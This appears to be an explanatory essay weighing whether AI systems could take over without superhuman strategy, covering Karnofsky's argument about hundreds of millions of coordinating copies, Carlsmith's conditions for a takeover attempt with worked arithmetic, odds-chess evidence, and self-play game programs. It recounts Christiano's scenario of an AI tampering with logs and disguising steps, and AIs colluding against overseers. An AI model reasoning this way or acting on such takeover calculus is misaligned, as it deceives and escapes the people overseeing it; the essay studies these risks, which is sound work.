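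Kosoy replied that the scores show only that the test stops being a useful measure beyond a certain point, where different people are better at different things. She asked whether there was really no such thing as business acumen, charisma or military genius. Barak said there was, but that great leaders also have to fit their situation. His examples were Steve Jobs, who made Apple enormously successful but failed with NeXT, and Abraham Lincoln, who might not have been the right president for the Cold War. Kosoy answered that the same could be said of any mathematician who proved a brilliant theorem in one field and got nowhere in another.

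Chief executives' modest average score also doesn't show that returns diminish, because the test may measure an ability that keeps helping but is only one of many that matter. Suppose that success as a chief executive depends equally on twelve unrelated traits, one of which the test measures, and that the people who reach the top are three standard deviations above the mean on the total. Their average on each trait would be 3/√12, or about 0.87 standard deviations above the mean. That is almost exactly the Swedish figure, even though a higher score helps at every level in this example. Twelve was chosen to match that figure, and nobody knows the real number.

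The table gives little sign of diminishing returns, since the scores rise steadily with the size of the firm. One commenter cited another study of the same Swedish data, which found a linear but not very large relationship between cognitive ability and the logarithm of both a firm's assets and its chief executive's pay. Edelman conceded that the point about chief executives might be the weakest in the essay. He said good evidence on how intelligence affects long-term planning was very hard to find, which was a major source of his uncertainty. He still thought short-term AI might give a human chief executive any advantage a smarter one would have had.

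### Learning to plan when feedback takes years

Even if brilliant long-term plans would be worthwhile, a system would still have to learn to make them. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. Barak and Edelman consider a system that gets its reward only after a long sequence of steps, each with some risk of a dead end. If the risk is 5% per step, about 60% of runs get through 10 steps (0.95¹⁰), but only about 0.6% get through 100 (0.95¹⁰⁰). At 100 steps, the system learns something from roughly one run in 170. AlphaZero avoided this problem partly because chess allows few legal moves, and partly because a program can go back to an earlier position and try something else, which the coach company can't do with its past decisions.

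This limit is easier to extend than the limit on forecasting. If the system learned to avoid nine out of ten dead ends, the risk per step would fall to 0.5%, and about 61% of runs would survive 100 steps. Cutting the risk per step tenfold allows plans about ten times as long with the same chance of success, whereas measuring the weather ten times more accurately extends the forecast by only ten days.

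Trainers can also reward progress along the way. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, mentioned in the LessWrong discussion that some people think almost every long task gives plenty of early feedback if one knows what to look for. He thought most planning consists of short pieces of thinking about long periods. A competent critic can take an afternoon to find the flaws in a five-year plan for the coach company. Christiano also noted that language models understand a good deal about how the world develops over time, although their basic training only teaches them to predict the next word.

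Barak replied by predicting that AI able to work on its own for a long time will consist of parts whose progress people can follow. He compared it to a self-driving car that crosses from New York to Los Angeles in many short drives. Nobody would train that car by repeatedly sending it across the country and rewarding it only when it arrived. Christiano thought something like this was the most likely outcome, but he worried that if trainers penalised individual steps they disliked while still rewarding success, the system might learn to disguise its steps.

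The essay is out of date in one respect. Barak and Edelman wrote in 2022 that the most exciting advances in deep learning had not come from reinforcement learning, but developers have since used it heavily to train their strongest models. Barak's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes continuing exponential improvement and points to a graph from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. Much of what METR measures is still short-term in the 2022 essay's sense, because someone can check the finished work. Tests in which language models plan against opponents over long periods are more relevant to that essay's claim.

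### Whether the helpers stay on the human side

Christiano sympathised with the scepticism about an AI outwitting humanity at three-dimensional chess. His main disagreement with Barak and Edelman was about the short-term systems that are supposed to keep people competitive. They expect a system trained on short-term objectives to stick to those objectives. Their example is GPT-3, an early language model. After about ten repetitions of "blah", another "blah" becomes very easy to predict, so a model optimising its total score over a long text might repeat the word for ever, despite a few bad scores at the start. GPT-3 doesn't do this, because its training scored each word separately.

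Christiano described how an AI might develop a long-term goal anyway. A business has an AI write software and judges it by results, so the AI learns to hide signs of trouble, such as by tampering with the logs. Weeks later the business finds out and trains the AI not to do that. The AI may learn not to tamper, or it may learn to tamper only in ways that people will never notice. In the second case, its goals now extend to what people discover in the future, although the business only wanted code. He guessed, "wildly" by his own account, that there was a 40% chance of a significant problem like this if developers kept using roughly the same methods. The AI systems that people rely on for defence might then side with the AIs attempting a takeover, and none of them would need superhuman long-term planning.

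One reply was that even a superhuman AI would find it very hard to hide the tampering almost perfectly, so some of the damage would show and people would become alarmed. Christiano agreed that AI would not be so good at tampering at first. But a business can quickly train away any problem that is common enough to hurt its profits, without dealing with the cause.

Barak has since put more emphasis on this problem. In 2022 he and Edelman thought that AI safety researchers relied too much on alignment, meaning giving AI the right values or goals, and should do more on prevention, such as provably secure software. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (January 2025), he argued for several imperfect layers of protection instead of waiting for an AI scientist to find one brilliant solution. By March 2026 he described better alignment as the main focus of his technical research. He also wrote that AI had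 arguably passed the level at which human supervision could keep it safe. He did not see very significant scheming or collusion among models, so he thought people could use them to monitor each other. If models did become schemers, he added, it would be hard even to measure their alignment.

The comparison between long-term AI and humans with AI now rests on something Barak thinks people must keep checking. He did not withdraw the claim about long-term planning in that post, and he thought the worst news in it was that society is not getting ready for AI. Edelman may never have held the 2022 view as firmly, since the essay was closer to Barak's views than to Edelman's, according to a note on the LessWrong version.

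### Forecasting and persuasion in "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, reached a similar conclusion by a different route in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) summarises their view that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, the car and the internet. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on the work, Narayanan stressed the large gap between what a model can do and how useful the products built on it are.

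Narayanan and Kapoor make two predictions that bear on strategy. One is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They think that much of the error in such forecasts comes from chance and that good human forecasters are already close to the limit. This is a stronger claim than Barak and Edelman's, who expect AI to be very useful up to a middling horizon. Anyone can check the prediction as new elections take place.

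The other prediction is that AI won't greatly outperform people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Barak and Edelman were just as sceptical about social manipulation, remarking that anyone who has tried to get a bone from a dog knows how little an advantage in intelligence helps. A commenter objected that he could clearly do this better than another dog could, since he could offer the dog something it wanted more.

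Neither author seems to have changed their view. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* answers common misunderstandings and announces a book, planned for 2027, that expands the framework. The response *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may well be so, but it doesn't make either prediction wrong.

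The prediction about persuasion is less reassuring than it seems, because an AI might be able to get human help without anyone acting against what they see as their own interests. Barak argued that people distrust machines and would keep them out of powerful positions unless they were far better than humans. Kosoy replied that an AI could pose as a human or work through one, and that plenty of people would volunteer if the job brought money and status.

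## The case that adequate strategy plus other advantages would be enough

An AI that can pay willing helpers, as Kosoy imagined, does not need a plan too complex for people to understand. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and now works at the AI company Anthropic, thinks AI systems could take over without such a plan. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, he agrees that Bostrom's superpowers would be dangerous, but argues that AI systems no more capable than people could also defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they acted together.

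### Several hundred million workers

Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that people keep building AI systems that want to overthrow humanity and that coordinate to do it. He leaves why they would want this to other posts. He imagines a first system that can do more or less anything a person working remotely from a computer can do, and works out how many copies its developer could run.

Training an AI system takes far more computation than running it. Adapting figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky supposes that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second to run. The computers that trained the system could then supply

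10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

of its work, which is about 300 million years, or some 300 million copies working for a year each. Karnofsky compares this with the workforces of Intel and Google (over 1,000 times as many), the US armed forces with their reserves (over 100 times) and the world's working-age population (5–10%). The copies could also earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on the same ones.

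The result depends on the ratio of two guesses, the compute used for training and the compute needed to run each copy. If training took only 10²⁸ operations and the second guess stayed the same, there would be about 3 million copies, enough to staff a very large company but not to rival civilisation. Karnofsky says the central estimates in Cotra's report would give a higher number than his. But 300 million capable workers without a sensible division of labour might achieve very little, so even this argument requires adequate strategy, meaning strategy about as good as that of capable human organisations.

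Most of that strategy would be waiting. Karnofsky compares the AI systems to a population before a revolution, which mostly avoids isolated, doomed attacks until it sees a chance to act together. He expects some warning signs, but notes that people in civil wars go from not fighting to fighting quickly. He also doubts that a balance of power between companies and governments would help, because if the AI systems on every side cooperated, only the total strength of AIs and humans would matter. He asks people who think software without a body is harmless to imagine a huge, highly skilled population on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

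Karnofsky admits that a takeover would be harder because people could switch off the computers. But he thinks a large population of AI systems would probably still find somewhere to run safely, perhaps with the help of human allies. He also thinks that running only a few copies would not remove the danger, because any system that escaped could use the world's other computers.

Sienicki and Sienicki make a more modest claim that supports the same conclusion. They argue that fairly limited systems can be hard to control, even without a revolt or 300 million copies, if people deploy them widely enough or connect them to important decisions.

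### Skill multiplied by resources

The trade between skill and numbers is easier to see with a formula. Suppose that each side's strength is its skill multiplied by its resources, and call the two strengths x and y. The first side's chance of winning could then be

x^m / (x^m + y^m),

where m measures how reliably the stronger side wins. Economists use formulas of this form to study lobbying and conflict, but here it is only an illustration. Nobody has measured m, or even skill, for a contest between AI systems and governments.

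An AI with a hundredth of its opponents' resources needs a hundred times their skill for even odds, whatever the value of m. With 50 times their skill, it is half as strong as they are, so it wins 33% of contests at m = 1 (0.5/1.5) and 20% at m = 2 (0.25/1.25).

In this formula, an AI with half its opponents' resources and equal skill has the same odds as one with a hundredth of their resources and 50 times their skill. Karnofsky's argument is attractive because companies know how to rent 50 times as many computers, while nobody knows what a strategist 50 times better than a good general would be like.

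The Elo formula for chess is the same formula with m = 1, if a player's strength is 10^(rating/400). A hundredfold advantage in strength is then a lead of 800 points, and a fiftyfold advantage is a lead of about 680. So "50 times as strong" has a precise meaning in chess, and one can also reduce a player's resources by removing pieces.

### Chess at material odds

Chess players of very different strength sometimes play "at odds", with the stronger one starting without certain pieces. titotal, whose rating is probably around 1,100, tried this against the chess engine Stockfish. With Stockfish's queen missing, titotal won nine games out of ten. With two bishops missing, the results were about even, and with one rook missing, titotal needed about 50 games to win once. A mediocre player with enough extra material can therefore beat a far better one. titotal concluded that humanity might defeat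 a brilliant AI if people discovered it early, while they still had far more resources. By the same reasoning, AI systems without superhuman strategy might defeat humanity if they had enough of an advantage in resources.

But Stockfish chooses its moves as though its opponent will find the best reply. A commenter on the LessWrong version of titotal's post objected that this wastes most of its chances when it is behind, because people do not play perfectly. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that also plays far better than any human, now has versions made for odds games. They avoid exchanging pieces even when that worsens their position, and they choose pawn structures that few people have experience with, as examples on the chess site Lichess show. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler observes that in odds chess the best moves matter much less than keeping up the tension, and that the program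 often has to accept falling even further behind. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* compares playing one of these versions to playing chess while tired, because the program is beatable but people keep blundering.

The side with less material avoids exchanges partly because even trades increase its relative disadvantage. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the project, explains in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) that being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4. In the contest formula, with equal skill and m = 1, the side with less material would win 47% of the time in the first case and 44% in the second. titotal, who had an extra queen, used the same arithmetic by exchanging pieces at every opportunity until the queen decided the game.

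The results below come from Kaufman's post, Marcogio9's *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024), and two of the project's reports, *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

| Leela plays without | Opponent | Time per player | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a knight | grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
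| a knight | grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura | a few minutes (blitz) | won 14–2 |
| a rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | won 9.5–4.5 |
| a rook | 17 players in Jerusalem, average rating 2166 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| a queen, against an opponent without a knight | grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | lost 14–20 |

Xiong was the only player with a winning score in that last challenge, although several other grandmasters tried. In Jerusalem, Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to a dozen games at once on a single graphics card. According to Stockfish's analysis, nobody beat it at rook odds with less than 97% accuracy. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow games Leela is evenly matched with a player rated about 2400 when it gives up a rook, and with one rated about 2600 when it gives up a knight.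 The time limit also matters a great deal. The rook-odds version performed at about 2900 in blitz against grandmasters in the world's top 50, but at only about 2300 in the slow Jerusalem games.

*The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) gives a rough exchange rate between skill and material, counting a knight as 3 points and a queen as 9. After the first piece, each point is worth roughly 70 Elo, or about 1.5 times the strength, so a player who gives up a queen instead of a knight needs about 11 times the strength to make up for the extra six points. The first piece is worth much more to skilled players. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that a knight is worth about 1,000 Elo when the weaker player is an International Master, about 600 when that player is rated 1800, and perhaps 50 for an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece anyway. Resources are likewise worth more to someone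 who knows how to use them, so a government that uses its regulators and armed forces badly may have a much smaller advantage over an AI than one would expect from its budget.

Measurements like these are rare in this debate, but they may not carry over to a takeover. Even without its queen, Leela starts with 30 points of material against 39, or 77% of what its opponent has. An AI that has just escaped from its developer might have a millionth of the resources of the world's governments, and there is no chess data for a gap that large. Chess also lacks betrayal and new technology, both of which titotal expects to favour the cleverer side.

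The odds versions also trained under unusually good conditions. According to Leela Chess Zero, ordinary networks played much worse with pieces missing, and one seemed to play as if its missing bishops were still on the board. They improved after training on games against an engine that imitated strong human players. An AI planning a takeover would have no such record of previous attempts to learn from.

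Finally, the human players in these matches could not consult a chess program, whereas Barak and Edelman expect people defending themselves against AI to use plenty of AI. Leela could also lose games without consequence. Losing only five of 31 games is an excellent tournament result, but an AI that fails in a takeover attempt may not get another chance.

### When an attempt would be worth the risk

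An AI that might lose has to ask whether it should try at all. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose definition of power Bales adopts, has worked out what that decision depends on. The AI must be able to make plans and carry them out. It must care about outcomes in the world, and care about them far enough ahead for a takeover to pay off. An AI that has five minutes to fetch a cup of coffee gains nothing from a takeover that would last a year. Beyond that, Carlsmith considers five things:

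- how content the AI is with its best peaceful alternative
- how much it would value the result of a successful takeover
- how averse it is to what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or harming people
- how bad a failed attempt would be for it
- how likely it is to succeed

A little arithmetic, which is not Carlsmith's, shows how they combine. Suppose that by the AI's own standards a failed takeover is worth 0, a successful one 100, and its best peaceful alternative A. Let C be the cost to it of doing things it is averse to. If p is its chance of success, a takeover attempt is worthwhile when 100p − C is greater than A, which means

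p > (A + C) / 100.

Let a failed takeover be worth 0 to an AI and a successful one 100. An AI that values its peaceful alternative at 60, and whose scruples count for another 10, would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success were better than 70%. An AI with an alternative worth 10 and no scruples would need only a better than 10% chance. At the 33% chance from the contest formula, only the second AI would attempt a takeover. An AI that dreaded failure more would place the peaceful alternative closer to 100, so it would need better odds.

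Carlsmith thinks that Bostrom and Yudkowsky's arguments depend heavily on assuming that some AI systems could take over very easily and by many different routes. If success is almost certain, the AI can ignore the risk of failure, and even a slight preference for power may be enough to motivate a takeover. In Bostrom's example, an AI whose only task is to make at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has made one. With many routes available, the AI could also choose one that avoids whatever it is averse to. If the odds were worse and the routes fewer, its exact motives would matter much more. For example, fairly imprecise training against deception might be enough to stop it if every available route involved deceiving people.

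This makes Karnofsky's case depend more on motives than Bostrom's does. An AI with only adequate strategy would need either strong reasons to prefer a takeover or advantages so large that it would probably win anyway. Its odds would also depend on how many other AI systems joined in. If it had a 2% chance of succeeding alone and a 60% chance with all the others, each system might sensibly behave as long as the rest behaved and revolt as soon as the rest revolted, so the systems could settle on either. This fits Karnofsky's comparison with revolutions and suggests that making it hard for AI systems to know what the others will do could prevent a revolt.

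### From powerful AI to powerless humans

Even successful AI systems would not necessarily disempower people. Bales distinguishes power to do things from power over others. A researcher who cures cancer gains a lot of power to do things without taking anything from anyone, and her patients gain some too. Bales thinks an AI might want power over people mainly to use their labour or to stop them from interfering.

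Both reasons apply only in what he calls a "Goldilocks zone". A weak AI could not gain power over people, while an enormously capable one might need nothing from them and have nothing to fear from them. The more capable AI could still harm people by taking resources they need, particularly if its goals covered vast scales and long periods. The AI systems Karnofsky describes, which have roughly human abilities, would probably be in this zone.

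But an AI in that position might do better by trading. If it used force, people would retaliate with the help of whatever AI they still controlled, and perhaps in alliance with rival AI systems. Bales cites economic research suggesting that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, but that trade with many partners can make it more likely, because no single partner is indispensable. Peaceful trade could still lead to a takeover, in the sense of a permanent loss of human control. In one of Bales's scenarios, people keep a flourishing Earth while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy, and humanity has no say in most of what happens.

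Bales ends with ten claims that matter to the argument. Four are that some AI systems pursue goals, some of those goals are very broad, people lack enough control over these systems, and the goals reward seeking power. Three more are that these systems are much more capable than people at a range of relevant tasks, that they outnumber people, and that people voluntarily give them substantial power. The other three are that the Goldilocks zone exists, that force works better than cooperation, and that AI systems gain power in ways that leave people with less. He does not think all ten have to be true for humanity to lose most of its power. None specifically requires strategic genius, although strategy could be one of the relevant tasks. He considers the existing arguments for these claims speculative.

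### Where the advantages would come from

Karnofsky's argument requires AI systems to have less strategic skill, but they would still have to obtain their other advantages. He argues that people would provide them, because using AI throughout the economy is profitable. This is plausible, and it means the systems could become powerful without any strategy of their own. It also means that people would have many chances to stop providing these advantages. They could restrict what the systems have access to, or use systems from different developers to check each other. If people did hold back, the AI systems would have to gain numbers and access despite resistance, and that would take the strategic skill the argument assumes they don't need.

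The assumption that AI systems would coordinate is just as demanding. Karnofsky notes that they could easily communicate, by email for example. But systems from competing developers would also need compatible goals and trust in each other's promises. Copies of a single model might coordinate more easily, though they would also be easier to switch off together.

A further objection is that the first AI systems with these other advantages may be unusually bad planners. People who write excellent software can usually also plan a house move, but AI systems can be very good at the first and poor at the second. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI agents have trouble with long tasks, which fits this pattern. If this weakness lasted, there might be hundreds of millions of very productive copies whose combined strategy was still worse than that of an ordinary well-run company.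 More copies would not necessarily help, since copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. The objection weakens as agents improve, and it matters less if the systems can fail several times without being stopped.

### The disputed questions of fact

Bostrom and Yudkowsky, Barak and Edelman, and Karnofsky disagree partly about how the world works, and evidence can bear on that. The main questions are:

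- **Can an AI learn strategy without millions of replays?** Even the competence that Karnofsky's case needs is in doubt if the skill comes only from practice under fixed rules.
- **How far ahead can anyone forecast political and social events?** If the limit lies further off than Barak and Edelman expect, an AI with better foresight could plan further ahead than its opponents.
- **How predictable are governments and other institutions in a crisis nobody has seen before?** An AI that could foresee their responses would need far fewer resources to get past them.
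- **Could an AI rehearse on simulated people and institutions?** Good simulations would give it some of the practice that Leela got from games against imitation humans.
- **How much can speed, money and access make up for ordinary planning?** Karnofsky's case depends on the answer being a great deal.
- **How quickly do rivals copy or neutralise an advantage?** If they do it quickly, a small lead in strategy will not grow into a decisive one.
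- **Would AI systems from different developers side with each other or with the people using them?** Karnofsky's scenario is most dangerous if they side with each other.

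## What programs that play Go, StarCraft and poker learned, and under what conditions

Nobody has trained a program on years of real contests between organisations, so there is no direct evidence yet on whether AI can learn strategy without millions of replays. The nearest evidence comes from games. Over the past decade, researchers have built programs that beat the best people at Go and poker, and most of these programs learned through self-play, playing against copies or earlier versions of themselves. Go players can see the whole board, poker players can't see each other's cards, and StarCraft players have no time to stop and think. Chess has both a fully visible board and time to think, so comparing these games shows which of those conveniences a program can do without.

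### Go, chess and shogi

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board and try to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. That version had learned partly from records of expert games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, then presented AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves and learned only by playing itself.

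AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers. For any position, the network outputs a probability p for each possible move and a value v, which estimates the result for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Before training, both outputs are nearly meaningless.

The program doesn't simply play the move with the highest p. It first runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. Each simulation starts from the current position and, at every step, follows the move with the highest total of

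Q + U, where U = c × P × √T / (1 + N).

Q is the average value that earlier simulations found after the move, and P is the network's initial estimate of the move's probability. N is the number of simulations that have tried the move, T is the number that have passed through the position, and c is a constant. U is therefore a bonus for moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried.

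Suppose c is 1 and 100 simulations have passed through a position. Move A has P = 0.5, Q = 0.10 and 80 visits, so its bonus is 0.5 × 10/81, or about 0.06, and its total is 0.16. Move B has P = 0.1, Q = 0.05 and 4 visits, so its bonus is 0.1 × 10/5, or 0.20, and its total is 0.25. The next simulation therefore tries B, even though its Q is lower. After five more visits to B, its bonus will have fallen by about half, and if its Q has not risen, the search will go back to A.

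When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the search, the network evaluates it, and the program updates Q for every move on the path to it. After the last simulation, the program generally plays the move with the most visits.

Training relies on the fact that the search usually picks better moves than the network does alone. The program plays a whole game against itself and stores, for every position, the share of visits that each move received, called π. At the end it adds the result z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. It then adjusts the network to make this quantity smaller:

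(z − v)² − Σ π log p

The first part of the training loss shrinks as the network gets better at predicting who wins. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those of the search. A small third term keeps the network's weights from growing too large. A better network makes the next search stronger, and games from that search make better training data.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues applied almost the same method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which captured pieces change sides, and called the program AlphaZero (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). Each match below had 100 games.

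| Self-taught program | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days | the AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol | 100 | – | 0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online | 89 | – | 11 |
| AlphaZero, chess | Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| AlphaZero, shogi | Elmo, the 2017 computer champion | 90 | 2 | 8 |
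| AlphaZero, Go | AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero did not lose a chess game to Stockfish, but it scored 64% with draws counted as half points, which corresponds to a lead of only about 100 Elo points. Its speed of learning is more striking. It overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, although it had 5,000 specialised processors generating its training games.

DeepMind also trained a network with the same design to predict human experts' moves. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within a day of training. Without learning from human games, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard human opening sequences and eventually favored some that professionals did not know. It was surprisingly late to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners learn in their first lessons. A program may therefore become strong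 in a very different way from humans, so it is risky to infer from one missing skill that it lacks harder ones.

Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength comes from looking ahead. Silver and colleagues rated it at 5,185 with search. When it simply played the move its network gave the highest probability, its rating was 3,055, slightly below that of the 2015 AlphaGo that beat the European champion. But a simulated Go move has the same effect as a real one, so the program's look-ahead has none of the growing error that Barak and Edelman expect in human affairs.

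AlphaZero's training method worked for both Go and chess, but DeepMind trained a separate program for each game, so the Go program's 700,000 training steps did not help the chess program.

### StarCraft II and the league

StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. They act simultaneously in real time and see only what is near their own units. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues estimated in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019) that their program, AlphaStar, had about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step, with thousands of steps in a ten-minute game.

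A program seldom discovers anything useful by trying random actions in a game like StarCraft. One that has learned to fight with ground troops will use aircraft badly at first and lose, so training steers it back to ground troops. It would have to take thousands of suitable actions in a row by chance to find out that aircraft are worth building.

AlphaStar began by imitating people. The team trained a network to predict each action in 971,000 recorded games by the top 22% of players. That alone produced a program rated above 84% of human players. When AlphaStar later learned by playing, the team preserved what it had learned from people by reducing its reward for straying too far from the imitation network and sometimes rewarding it for following a strategy from a human game.

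In a smaller test, the team trained the program without human data. It reached an Elo rating of 149, on a scale where a program that does nothing has 0 and the easiest opponent supplied with the game has 418. Imitation alone reached 936, and imitation followed by full training reached 1,540. Self-play alone had been enough for Go and chess, but in this test it produced a program weaker than the game's easiest opponent.

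The second difficulty is that strategies can beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. A program that practises only against its current self can go round the circle for ever while appearing to improve. In one comparison, plain self-play gave a rating nearly as high as the team's preferred mixture of opponents (1,519 against 1,540), but the program forgot more. It won only 46% of games against the past version that gave it the most trouble, compared with 71% under the mixture.

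The team's answer was a league, in which programs trained against current and past versions of one another. It had three kinds of member:

- **Main agents** had to beat everyone. They spent 35% of their games on self-play and most of the rest on past league members, meeting the hardest ones most often.
- **Main exploiters** played against the main agents, looking for any weakness, however silly the strategy that exposed it.
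- **League exploiters** looked for strategies that no member of the league could beat.

The matchmaking rule gives an opponent the weight (1 − x)^k, where x is the agent's chance of beating that opponent and k sets how strongly the rule favours hard opponents. With k = 1 and three past opponents that the agent beats 100%, 90% and 50% of the time, the weights are 0, 0.1 and 0.5. The agent never meets the first, and it plays the third five times as often as the second. The agent therefore keeps training against a rare strategy that reliably beats it, even if its average win rate is high. Adding both kinds of exploiter to the small test raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

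AlphaStar's exploiters were often poor players in general, since each needed only one trick that worked. An organisation does something similar when it hires people to attack its plans, and AlphaStar is fairly good evidence that this helps. The full league ran for 44 days and produced almost 900 different players.

DeepMind also limited AlphaStar so that it could not win by clicking faster than any person. It could make at most 22 distinct actions in five seconds, and it had to move a camera around the map as people do, which hid some information about enemy units outside the view. It took about 110 milliseconds to respond. It also had to decide in advance when to look again, typically after 370 milliseconds, so it could react late to a surprise. These limits did little harm to its play. In the small test, its rating fell from 1,540 to 1,419 when the team allowed only a quarter of the actions,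 and to 1,392 when the team removed the action limit altogether. The team guessed that the unlimited version focused on controlling individual units and learned fewer strategies.

AlphaStar then played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official matchmaking service. It won 61 of its last 90 games, 30 of which it played with each of the game's three races. Its ratings were between 5,835 and 6,275, above 99.8% of ranked players. According to DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), no AI had previously entered the top league of a major esport while playing the full game. Its play was not superhuman, since Dario Wünsch, a professional player who advised the team, averaged 6,336 on the same service.

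Vinyals and colleagues point out that because AlphaStar played anonymously, their test doesn't directly measure whether people could exploit it by playing it repeatedly. An earlier version had beaten two professionals 10–0 under looser limits, then lost another game when it had to use the game's camera. In 2019 the developers of a poker program observed that top players had at first lost to AlphaStar and to a program for another video game, Dota 2, but had learned to beat both with experience.

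### Poker and regret

Poker programs try to compute a strategy that nobody can exploit, even by studying it. In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, each player holds two private cards and can bet any amount up to all their chips. A player who bets only with good cards reveals that they have them, so a good strategy has to include bluffs in the right proportion.

Brown and Sandholm (2017) computed such proportions for their program Libratus with counterfactual regret minimisation. The program plays against itself and, after each hand, calculates how much better or worse each alternative action would have done at every decision. This difference is the action's regret. The program adds up each action's regrets over all the hands, and the next time it faces that decision, it chooses actions with higher total regret more often.

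Rock-paper-scissors, scored as before, is small enough to work through. One common rule is to choose each move with probability proportional to its total regret, counting negative regrets as zero.

| Round | Chances of rock, paper, scissors | Opponent plays | What each move would earn | Average earned | Total regrets afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | rock | 0, 1, −1 | 0 | 0, 1, −1 |
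| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | scissors | 1, −1, 0 | −1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | … | … | … | … |

In round 2 the program is certain to play paper, because paper is the only move with positive regret. It loses to scissors. Rock would have earned 1 instead of −1, so rock's regret rises by 2. The program's strategy can change sharply from round to round, and in round 3 it has no chance of playing scissors. But if both sides learn this way in a two-player zero-sum game, their average strategies over all the rounds converge on an equilibrium, which here means playing each move a third of the time.

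No-limit hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, so Libratus can't do this for the whole game. It first solves a simplified version, in which a bet of $101 counts as a bet of $100 and similar hands count as the same hand. Brown and Sandholm call the solution the blueprint. Libratus follows it in the first two of the four betting rounds, then works out the rest of the hand in much more detail while playing it.

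Searching during play is harder in poker than in Go. Suppose a search program secretly picks rock, paper or scissors first and assumes its opponent will answer with the equilibrium mix of one third each. All three moves then look equally good, so the program may play rock every time, and an opponent who notices will always play paper. To avoid this, Libratus uses the blueprint to estimate what each hand the opponent might hold is worth, then looks for a more detailed strategy that leaves the opponent no better off with any of those hands. It repeats the calculation whenever the opponent bets an amount outside its simplified game. In *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017), the companion paper on this technique, the best version was much harder to exploit than rounding the bet to the nearest familiar size.

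Search also made Libratus stronger. Playing only its blueprint, the strategy it had computed in advance, it lost to the previous best poker program by 8 ± 15 thousandths of a big blind (a forced bet that sets the scale of the stakes) per hand. With the full search, it won by 63 ± 28 thousandths.

In January 2017 the poker program Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialised in the two-player game. It beat all four, winning by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand, or about 17,600 in total. Every night it identified the bet sizes the professionals had used most that day and computed proper replies to some of those missing from its precomputed strategy, so their search for its weaknesses helped it improve. It mostly didn't try to exploit their mistakes, because doing so would have made it exploitable.

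### More players and more hidden information

The guarantee behind Libratus doesn't extend to six players, because each could follow an equilibrium strategy without their combined strategies forming an equilibrium. In 2019 Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, tried regret minimisation with six players anyway. Their program Pluribus learned by self-play for eight days on one server, which they estimated would cost about $144 to rent for that time. During play, its search allowed for each opponent to follow the strategy Pluribus had learned in self-play, or a version of it that leaned towards folding, calling or raising.

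Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13, and won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. In a second experiment, two professionals each played alone against five copies of the program, which won 32 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 15. These margins are less certain than that of Libratus, because the first is a little under two standard errors above zero and one of the two professionals in the second experiment lost by an amount that chance could explain. But the results were fairly steady from day to day, so the professionals apparently did not find a weakness they could use. The lack of a theoretical guarantee seems to have done little harm in this game.

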